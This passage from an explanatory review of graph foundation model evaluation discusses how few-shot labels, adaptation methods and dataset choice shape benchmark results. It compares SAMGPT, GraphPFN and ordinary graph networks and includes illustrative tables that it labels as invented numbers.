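LLaGA handled noisy features better than missing links, the opposite of UniGraph2. Many of the ordinary graph networks were fairly stable under both. Noise and deletion destroy information, so some of the losses may have been unavoidable, and the results don't measure robustness to a re-encoding that preserves all the information. They do show that a model can be more robust to one kind of change than to another, so "robust to changes in the graph" is too vague a description.

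Rankings also changed between WN18RR and FB15K-237, which Yu and colleagues classify as having the same topic (common-sense knowledge) and the same format (relational graph). Guo and colleagues tested whether models could complete missing facts about entities held out of training, and scored them by how high they ranked the right answer (1 is perfect). BGRL, a self-supervised method, was best on WN18RR with 0.231 but scored 0.088 on FB15K-237. OFA was best on FB15K-237 with 0.186 but scored 0.075 on WN18RR. This supports Yu and colleagues' view that differences between individual datasets can matter more than topic, and suggests that they can also matter more than format.

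The molecular results show that ranking models only by how much their scores drop can be misleading. On the BACE dataset, GraphSAGE's score dropped the least when the test molecules had new core structures, from 66.7 to 56.9 on a scale where guessing scores 50. OFA's dropped much more, from 84.0 to 66.6, but was still higher than GraphSAGE's, so OFA would be the better choice for a chemist screening new structures.

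Guo and colleagues conclude that foundation-era models have strengths on particular axes rather than a general advantage in safety. Their results agree with the uneven performance in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, but they cannot confirm its findings about format. All 25 datasets in GRL-Safety are text-attributed, and the same language model turns the text into 768 numbers for every method that uses features. The comparisons are cleaner partly because this removes the differences in format that Yu and colleagues set out to study.

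## How does few-shot adaptation change what is measured?

Labelled examples from the target contain information about both the new task and the new format. Suppose a developer adapts the model from the notes example using five scanned legal notes on which a clerk has marked the deadline. The model can learn from them what counts as a deadline in law, but also what a scan looks like and where dates tend to appear on the page. If it then does well on other scanned legal notes, it may already have been able to handle scans before adaptation, or it may have learned to from those five examples.

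A few labels can eliminate the failures caused by some format shifts. The clinic's model that flags adults under 50 kilograms fails when the records are in pounds. If staff label a few dozen patients and refit the cut-off, it moves to about 110 pounds and the failure disappears. Anyone who tested the model only after refitting would wrongly conclude that the original model was robust to a change of units.

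K counts only labels, so it understates what a graph model learns about the target. In node classification, the model normally receives the whole target graph, including the test nodes' features and links but not their labels. The model can therefore adjust to the target's format even when K is zero.

### Four ways to adapt

Developers can use the target's labels in several ways, and each affects what the score means.

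| Method | What the target's labels change | What else the score may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot use | Nothing, because there are none | Hints in the instructions or class names |
| Frozen model with an adapter | A small added component | How much the adapter is able to learn |
| Full fine-tuning | All the model's parameters | Learning that an untrained model could also do |
| Examples in the input | Only the input | Learning from the examples while predicting |

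The last method, in-context learning, leaves the weights unchanged, so it is easy to confuse with zero-shot use. *Turning Tabular Foundation Models into Graph Foundation Models* (Eremeev, Platonov et al., 2025) criticizes the developers of two GFMs, OpenGraph and AnyGraph, for this confusion. Both models add an artificial node for each class, link it to the labelled nodes of that class, and classify a new node by predicting which class node it should link to. The developers called this zero-shot because it involves no fine-tuning, and compared it with the one-shot and five-shot results of other models. But the method needs labelled nodes, and the OpenGraph and AnyGraph papers do not clearly report how many they used. A "zero-shot" model with hundreds of labels could easily beat a five-shot model even if it transfers no better.

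A frozen model with an adapter has the opposite problem, because the adapter may be the cause of a low score. If the pre-trained network represents scans well but the adapter is too simple to pick out deadlines, the developer might wrongly attribute the low score to the scans. Fine-tuning the whole model would help identify the cause, although it can overfit when there are only a few labels.

### Transfer or quick learning?

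A more informative test repeats the adaptation with different numbers of labels and plots the scores against K. It also trains a model from scratch on the same labels at each K. Let a(K) be the pre-trained model's score after K labels per class and b(K) the score of the model trained from scratch. Then

gain from pre-training at K = a(K) − b(K)

learning from the target's labels = a(K) − a(0)

The second quantity is defined only for models that can predict without labels. In an invented example, two pre-trained models read scanned legal notes and predict whether a deadline falls within a month.

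| Accuracy (%), invented numbers | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 76 | 77 | 79 | 82 |
| Model F | 52 | 62 | 79 | 88 |
| Trained from scratch | 50 | 54 | 66 | 86 |

Models E and F tie in a five-shot benchmark, each 13 points ahead of the model trained from scratch. Model E could do most of the task before it received any labels. Model F could do almost none of it, but its pre-training let it learn quickly once it had labels. A firm with no labelled notes should choose E, and a firm that can label a hundred should choose F. Comparing them with the baseline at K = 5 shows that pre-training helped both models, but not how it helped each one.

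We can also use the curves to measure the value of pre-training as the number of labels the model trained from scratch would need to catch up. In this example, it needs between 5 and 50 per class to reach Model E's starting score. This is often easier to interpret than a difference in accuracy, since a hospital can work out what labelling 50 more notes would cost.

A model learns about both the task and the format from each additional label, so a single few-shot curve does not separate them. In a crossed design, researchers can plot a curve for each of the four combinations of subject and format. If the gap between typed and scanned notes closes after two labels while the gap between medical and legal notes remains after fifty, the format took far fewer labels to learn than the subject. Researchers should then report the representation effect at each number of labels, K, because it will be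 large at K = 0 and close to zero at K = 2.

### One label and five labels

Yu and colleagues tested the GFMs and the from-scratch baselines, GCN and GAT, with one and with five labels per class, which gives two points on each curve. The table shows results for Pubmed, which has three classes, and Products, which has 47. Dashes mark models that could not run or did not finish in time.

| Accuracy (%) | Pubmed, K = 1 | Pubmed, K = 5 | Products, K = 1 | Products, K = 5 |
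|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no pre-training | 48.6 | 64.3 | 21.1 | 35.0 |
| GAT, no pre-training | 45.5 | 65.7 | 22.1 | 43.7 |
| GFT | 53.6 | 65.7 | 11.4 | 20.8 |
| SAMGPT | 49.2 | 62.2 | 22.7 | 31.2 |
| UniGraph2 | 45.3 | 58.0 | 22.6 | 26.6 |
| MDGPT | 40.5 | 53.6 | 16.0 | 25.6 |
| MDGFM | 39.5 | 51.7 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| GCOPE | 41.9 | 59.1 | – | – |
| G2P2 | 48.6 | 56.6 | – | – |
| GraphCLIP | 36.7 | 45.6 | – | – |

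With one label per class, GFT leads on Pubmed by about five points and SAMGPT narrowly leads on Products. With five labels per class, GFT and GAT are tied on Pubmed, and the other seven GFMs are behind both ordinary networks. On Products, both networks beat every GFM that finished, GAT by more than 12 points. GCN also overtakes SAMGPT on Wiki, a graph of general facts, where its accuracy rises from 9.4% to 21.5% while SAMGPT's rises from 11.5% to 15.2%.

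We can roughly convert GFT's lead on Pubmed into labels. If GCN's accuracy rose in a straight line between one and five labels per class, it would reach GFT's one-shot score at about 2.3. Learning curves usually flatten, so the true number is probably lower. On this graph, pre-training therefore saved labelling about four more papers at most.

Yu and colleagues write that the five-shot results show the same qualitative patterns as the one-shot results. This is true of the best GFM on each task, which beat both networks in 13 of 14 unseen tasks with one label per class and in 12 with five. But in two of those 12 the lead was 0.02 points, far smaller than the variation between episodes. The change is clearer for SAMGPT alone, which beat GCN in 11 of the 14 tasks with one label per class and in eight with five.

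The GFMs kept a large lead on two graphs. On T-Finance, UniGraph2 scored 69.1% with five labels per class and GAT scored 59.1%. On Wikipedia, SAMGPT scored 58.1% and GAT scored 48.1%. Neither ordinary network did better than guessing on Wikipedia at either K, so they had learned almost nothing from the labels, and comparing the GFMs with them there can't show how many labels pre-training could replace.

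Pre-training can still help with five labels per class. On Cora, GraphPrompt, pre-trained on Cora alone, scored 72.8% in this setting, compared with 69.9% for GCN and 64.4% for the best GFM. The GFMs' adaptation method may also limit their accuracy. Five of the eight adapt only through a small set of learned prompts, whereas GCN and GAT can adjust all their parameters. Fully fine-tuning SAMGPT at K = 5 would show whether its flatter curve comes from its pre-training or from its adapter. Two values of K are too few to show where the curves cross.

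### With a tenth of the nodes labelled

*A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction* (June 2026), by Oleg Platonov and three colleagues, tests GFMs with many more training labels than few-shot tests use. It uses ten datasets from GraphLand, the collection of industrial graphs with mixed tabular features, and splits the nodes into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. In tolokers-2, a network of 11,758 workers on a crowdsourcing platform, this gives nearly 1,200 training labels, compared with two in a one-shot test.

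The baselines are also stronger. Platonov and colleagues used four types of graph network, each in two improved versions with components such as skip connections, which let information bypass a layer. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each network on each dataset. They tried ten learning rates for the GFMs that need fine-tuning, because the architecture is fixed and each run takes more compute.

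They tested nine GFMs. Three of them, SAMGPT, GCOPE and MDGFM, are also in Yu and colleagues' benchmark. These three can only classify, so they ran on four of the ten datasets. The table gives accuracy for hm-categories, where the nodes are products, and average precision for the other three datasets, which have two classes each. Average precision measures how well a model ranks nodes of the positive class above the rest, and 100 is perfect.

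| Score | hm-categories | tolokers-2 | city-reviews | artnet-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best tuned graph network | 73.5 | 58.9 | 78.5 | 49.4 |
| Worst tuned graph network | 62.5 | 53.5 | 76.6 | 45.5 |
| SAMGPT | 14.6 | 36.9 | 46.4 | 16.2 |
| GCOPE | 19.6 | 28.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| MDGFM | 9.1 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 15.5 |
| GraphPFN, examples in the input | 55.3 | 61.3 | 80.3 | 51.8 |
| GraphPFN, fine-tuned | 78.7 | 62.8 | 80.9 | 53.5 |

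Six GFMs (SAMGPT, GCOPE, MDGFM, OpenGraph, AnyGraph and TS-GNN) perform far worse than even the worst tuned network on all four datasets. The remaining three, GraphPFN, G2T-FM and TAG, usually beat the tuned networks, and fine-tuned GraphPFN is the best model on all ten datasets.

The two GraphPFN rows use the same pre-trained model and the same labels, but their scores on hm-categories differ by 23 points. GraphPFN does worse than all eight graph networks on that dataset when the examples are given in its input, and better than all of them after fine-tuning. A benchmark's conclusion about this pre-training would therefore depend on which method it allowed. Fine-tuning doesn't always help, since it lowered G2T-FM's score on tolokers-2 from 61.6 to 59.8.

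GraphPFN and similar models are slow to make predictions. On city-reviews, GraphPFN took about a minute and a half, while the best-tuned graph networks took about a second or less. GraphPFN can be quicker to set up, though, because it needs less tuning.

### Pre-training on graphs about nothing

The three successful models are prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which developers pre-train to predict from labelled examples. In each training step, the model receives an artificial dataset in which some items have labels (the context, C) and others don't. It predicts the missing labels, and training adjusts its weights θ to minimize

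L(θ) = −E[log q_θ(y | x, C)]

where q_θ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y of item x, and E is an average over artificial datasets. A model that did this perfectly would output

p(y | x, C) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | C) dφ

where φ is a rule that could have generated the data. In words, the model would average the predictions of every rule that its developers' generator can produce, giving more weight to the rules that fit the labelled examples. Its pre-training is practice in quick learning.

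G2T-FM and TAG use models built for ordinary tables. Eremeev, Platonov and colleagues made G2T-FM by turning a graph into a table with one row per node. Each row contains the node's own features, the average, highest and lowest values among its neighbours, and measures of its position, such as its number of links. This is a form of canonicalization, and it works less well when the features come from text. On a network of users of a question-answering website, G2T-FM with its stronger table model scored 15.3 in average precision when given labelled examples in its input, below a tuned GAT at 16.8. After fine-tuning on the same labels, it scored 20.2. The paper attributes such weaknesses to the table model's lack of training on such features. If that is right, adaptation can hide a representation shift when only the fine-tuned score is reported.

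*GraphPFN* (Eremeev, Bazhenov and colleagues, 2025) starts from one of these table models and adds layers that pass information along a graph's links. It trains only the new layers, on 2.24 million artificial datasets. The generator creates graphs with overlapping communities and adds many nodes with few links. It then runs random numbers through random neural networks to produce features and labels, and lets some of these features and labels depend on a node's neighbours.

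The graphs GraphPFN was pretrained on have no subject matter, such as papers, products or people, so its success on industrial graphs cannot come from having learned about a related topic. The model has learned how labels tend to depend on features and links, and it takes everything specific to the target graph from the labelled nodes. Calling this semantic generalization is awkward, even though the model meets the usual definition by performing well under a content shift.

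Format still matters for such a model. The generator mostly produces graphs that resemble social networks and the web. In a sample of 1,000, the average distance between two nodes was never more than 9.8 links, whereas in the road network city-roads-M it is about 130. Eremeev, Bazhenov and colleagues also pre-trained the model on simpler random graphs, in which any two nodes are equally likely to be linked. After the first stage of pre-training, this version did better than the standard one on the road network (63.8 against 61.7) but much worse on tolokers-2 (45.3 against 59.0). They suggest that the simpler graphs suit roads because those graphs don't impose communities. The artificial graphs have no topic, so this comparison isolates the effect of pre-training structure better than most comparisons between real graphs can, but it covers only one road network.

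The paper also tested whether the added layers helped only because they made the model more powerful, by giving them random weights instead of pre-trained ones and fine-tuning the model in the same way. Scores fell on all eight datasets, from 60.9 to 48.6 on tolokers-2 and from 80.5 to 78.9 on city-reviews. Other benchmarks could copy this control, because a baseline with a different architecture, such as GCN, can't separate the effect of pre-training from that of design. However, the control removes only the pre-training on graphs, since the underlying table model keeps its own pre-training.

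### Why the two benchmarks disagree

SAMGPT is among the best models in one benchmark and far behind ordinary networks in the other. Eremeev, Platonov and colleagues had already found a similar conflict with earlier few-shot studies. They suggest that the number of labels, the choice of datasets and the tuning of the baselines could explain it, but they do not test these explanations separately.

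The number of labels probably explains part of the difference, but not all of it. Ordinary networks improve quickly between one and five labels per class on several graphs, and they probably keep improving with more. On Pubmed, however, GCOPE was 6.8 points behind GCN with one label per class and 5.2 behind with five. In Eremeev and colleagues' tests, with 10% of the nodes labelled, it was 6.1 behind. The two teams used different versions of GCN and different settings, so the three gaps cannot be read as a trend, but none of them shows GCOPE ahead on this graph.

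The results seem to depend heavily on the choice of datasets. Eremeev and colleagues used the same share of labels and a similar tuning procedure throughout, yet GCOPE trailed GCN by as little as 1.5 points on a graph of Amazon products and as much as 30 on artnet-exp. Part of this range arises because they measured accuracy on some datasets and average precision on others. On the Amazon graph, TS-GNN, one of the weaker GFMs, beat all the networks trained from scratch, by 1.4 points.

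GraphLand's tables may be hard for SAMGPT and MDGFM because of how these models process features. Compressing the features to 50 numbers, as in Yu and colleagues' tests, would lose little from tolokers-2 or city-reviews, which have only 16 and 37 features. The problem is more likely that the compressed numbers have no common meaning across graphs, and that the adapter could not make up for this even with thousands of labels.

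The effect of tuning is the hardest to judge, because Platonov and colleagues report results only for tuned networks. On tolokers-2, their eight networks differ by only 5.4 points, while SAMGPT is 16.7 points behind the worst of them. Tuning would have to matter much more than the choice of network to explain that gap.

Both teams also tested their own models. Several researchers on the few-shot benchmark built SAMGPT and MDGPT, and Platonov and colleagues built GraphPFN and G2T-FM. Developers know best how to run their own models, and each team's choice of labels and datasets suits its own approach, though this doesn't make either set of results wrong.

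Researchers could settle much of this by giving SAMGPT, GraphPFN and GCN the same 1, 5, 20, 100 and 1,000 labels per class on a few graphs from each benchmark, as far as the graphs allow. They would run GCN once with default settings and once after tuning. Labels used for tuning would have to count towards the total, because a model trained on five labels per class but tuned on a thousand others isn't really a five-shot model. None of these papers tests GraphPFN with fewer than 10% of the nodes labelled. It might do even better with one label per class, since it was pre-trained to learn from examples, but its artificial datasets had at least 1,000 nodes each and may have included few tasks with only two or three labels. Yu and colleagues' benchmark would probably exclude it anyway, because it needs labels during pre-training, even though these are artificial.

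### What examples in a prompt teach a language model

Worked examples in a prompt can teach a language model the format as well as the task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in such examples with random ones. The accuracy of 12 models, including GPT-3, barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples had helped mainly by showing the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the layout of the prompt. The models could evidently do many of these tasks already, and the examples helped them identify which one to perform.

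*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, a 2023 reply by Jerry Wei and colleagues, limits this conclusion. They reversed the answers in the examples, such as by labelling positive film reviews as negative. Small models largely ignored the reversal, but large ones often followed it, so the large models were learning the link between text and answer from the prompt. All these models are now old, and current ones may behave differently. Examples can also make a model perform worse, as may have happened to GPT-5.4 in the LegalBench tests.

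In a benchmark of representation shift, a five-shot prompt may therefore show the model the representation it is being tested on. If the five examples are scanned legal notes, the model no longer has to handle scans without help. A baseline trained from scratch on those notes is of little use, because no language model can learn to read from five notes. Researchers can instead change what the examples reveal, such as by taking them from unrelated content in the same format. The table shows how this might work for a model that finds deadlines in scanned legal notes.

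| Five examples in the prompt | What they reveal | Accuracy (%), invented numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 52 |
| Scanned recipes with the cooking time marked | The format | 64 |
| Typed legal notes with the deadline marked | The subject and the task | 57 |
| Scanned legal notes with the deadline marked | All three | 70 |

The full examples raise accuracy by 18 points. The recipes alone, which contain no law or deadlines, raise it by 12, so the format alone can produce most of the improvement. If the recipes had added nothing and the typed notes had added 16 points, the model would mainly have been learning the task from the examples. The two partial gains need not add up to the full gain, for the same reason that content and representation effects need not.

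The comparison is fair only if the examples are similar in number, length and order. Recipes also reveal a little about the task, since they show that the model should pick out one detail and how to write the answer. Another version with scanned recipes and randomly chosen answers would show how much that matters. For graphs, researchers could first adapt a model to labelled nodes in DBLP, then test it on a shopping graph that also has several node types but few labels. If this helped much more than adapting to the same labels in a version of DBLP without node types, the model would probably have learned something about the format that it could use on a new subject.
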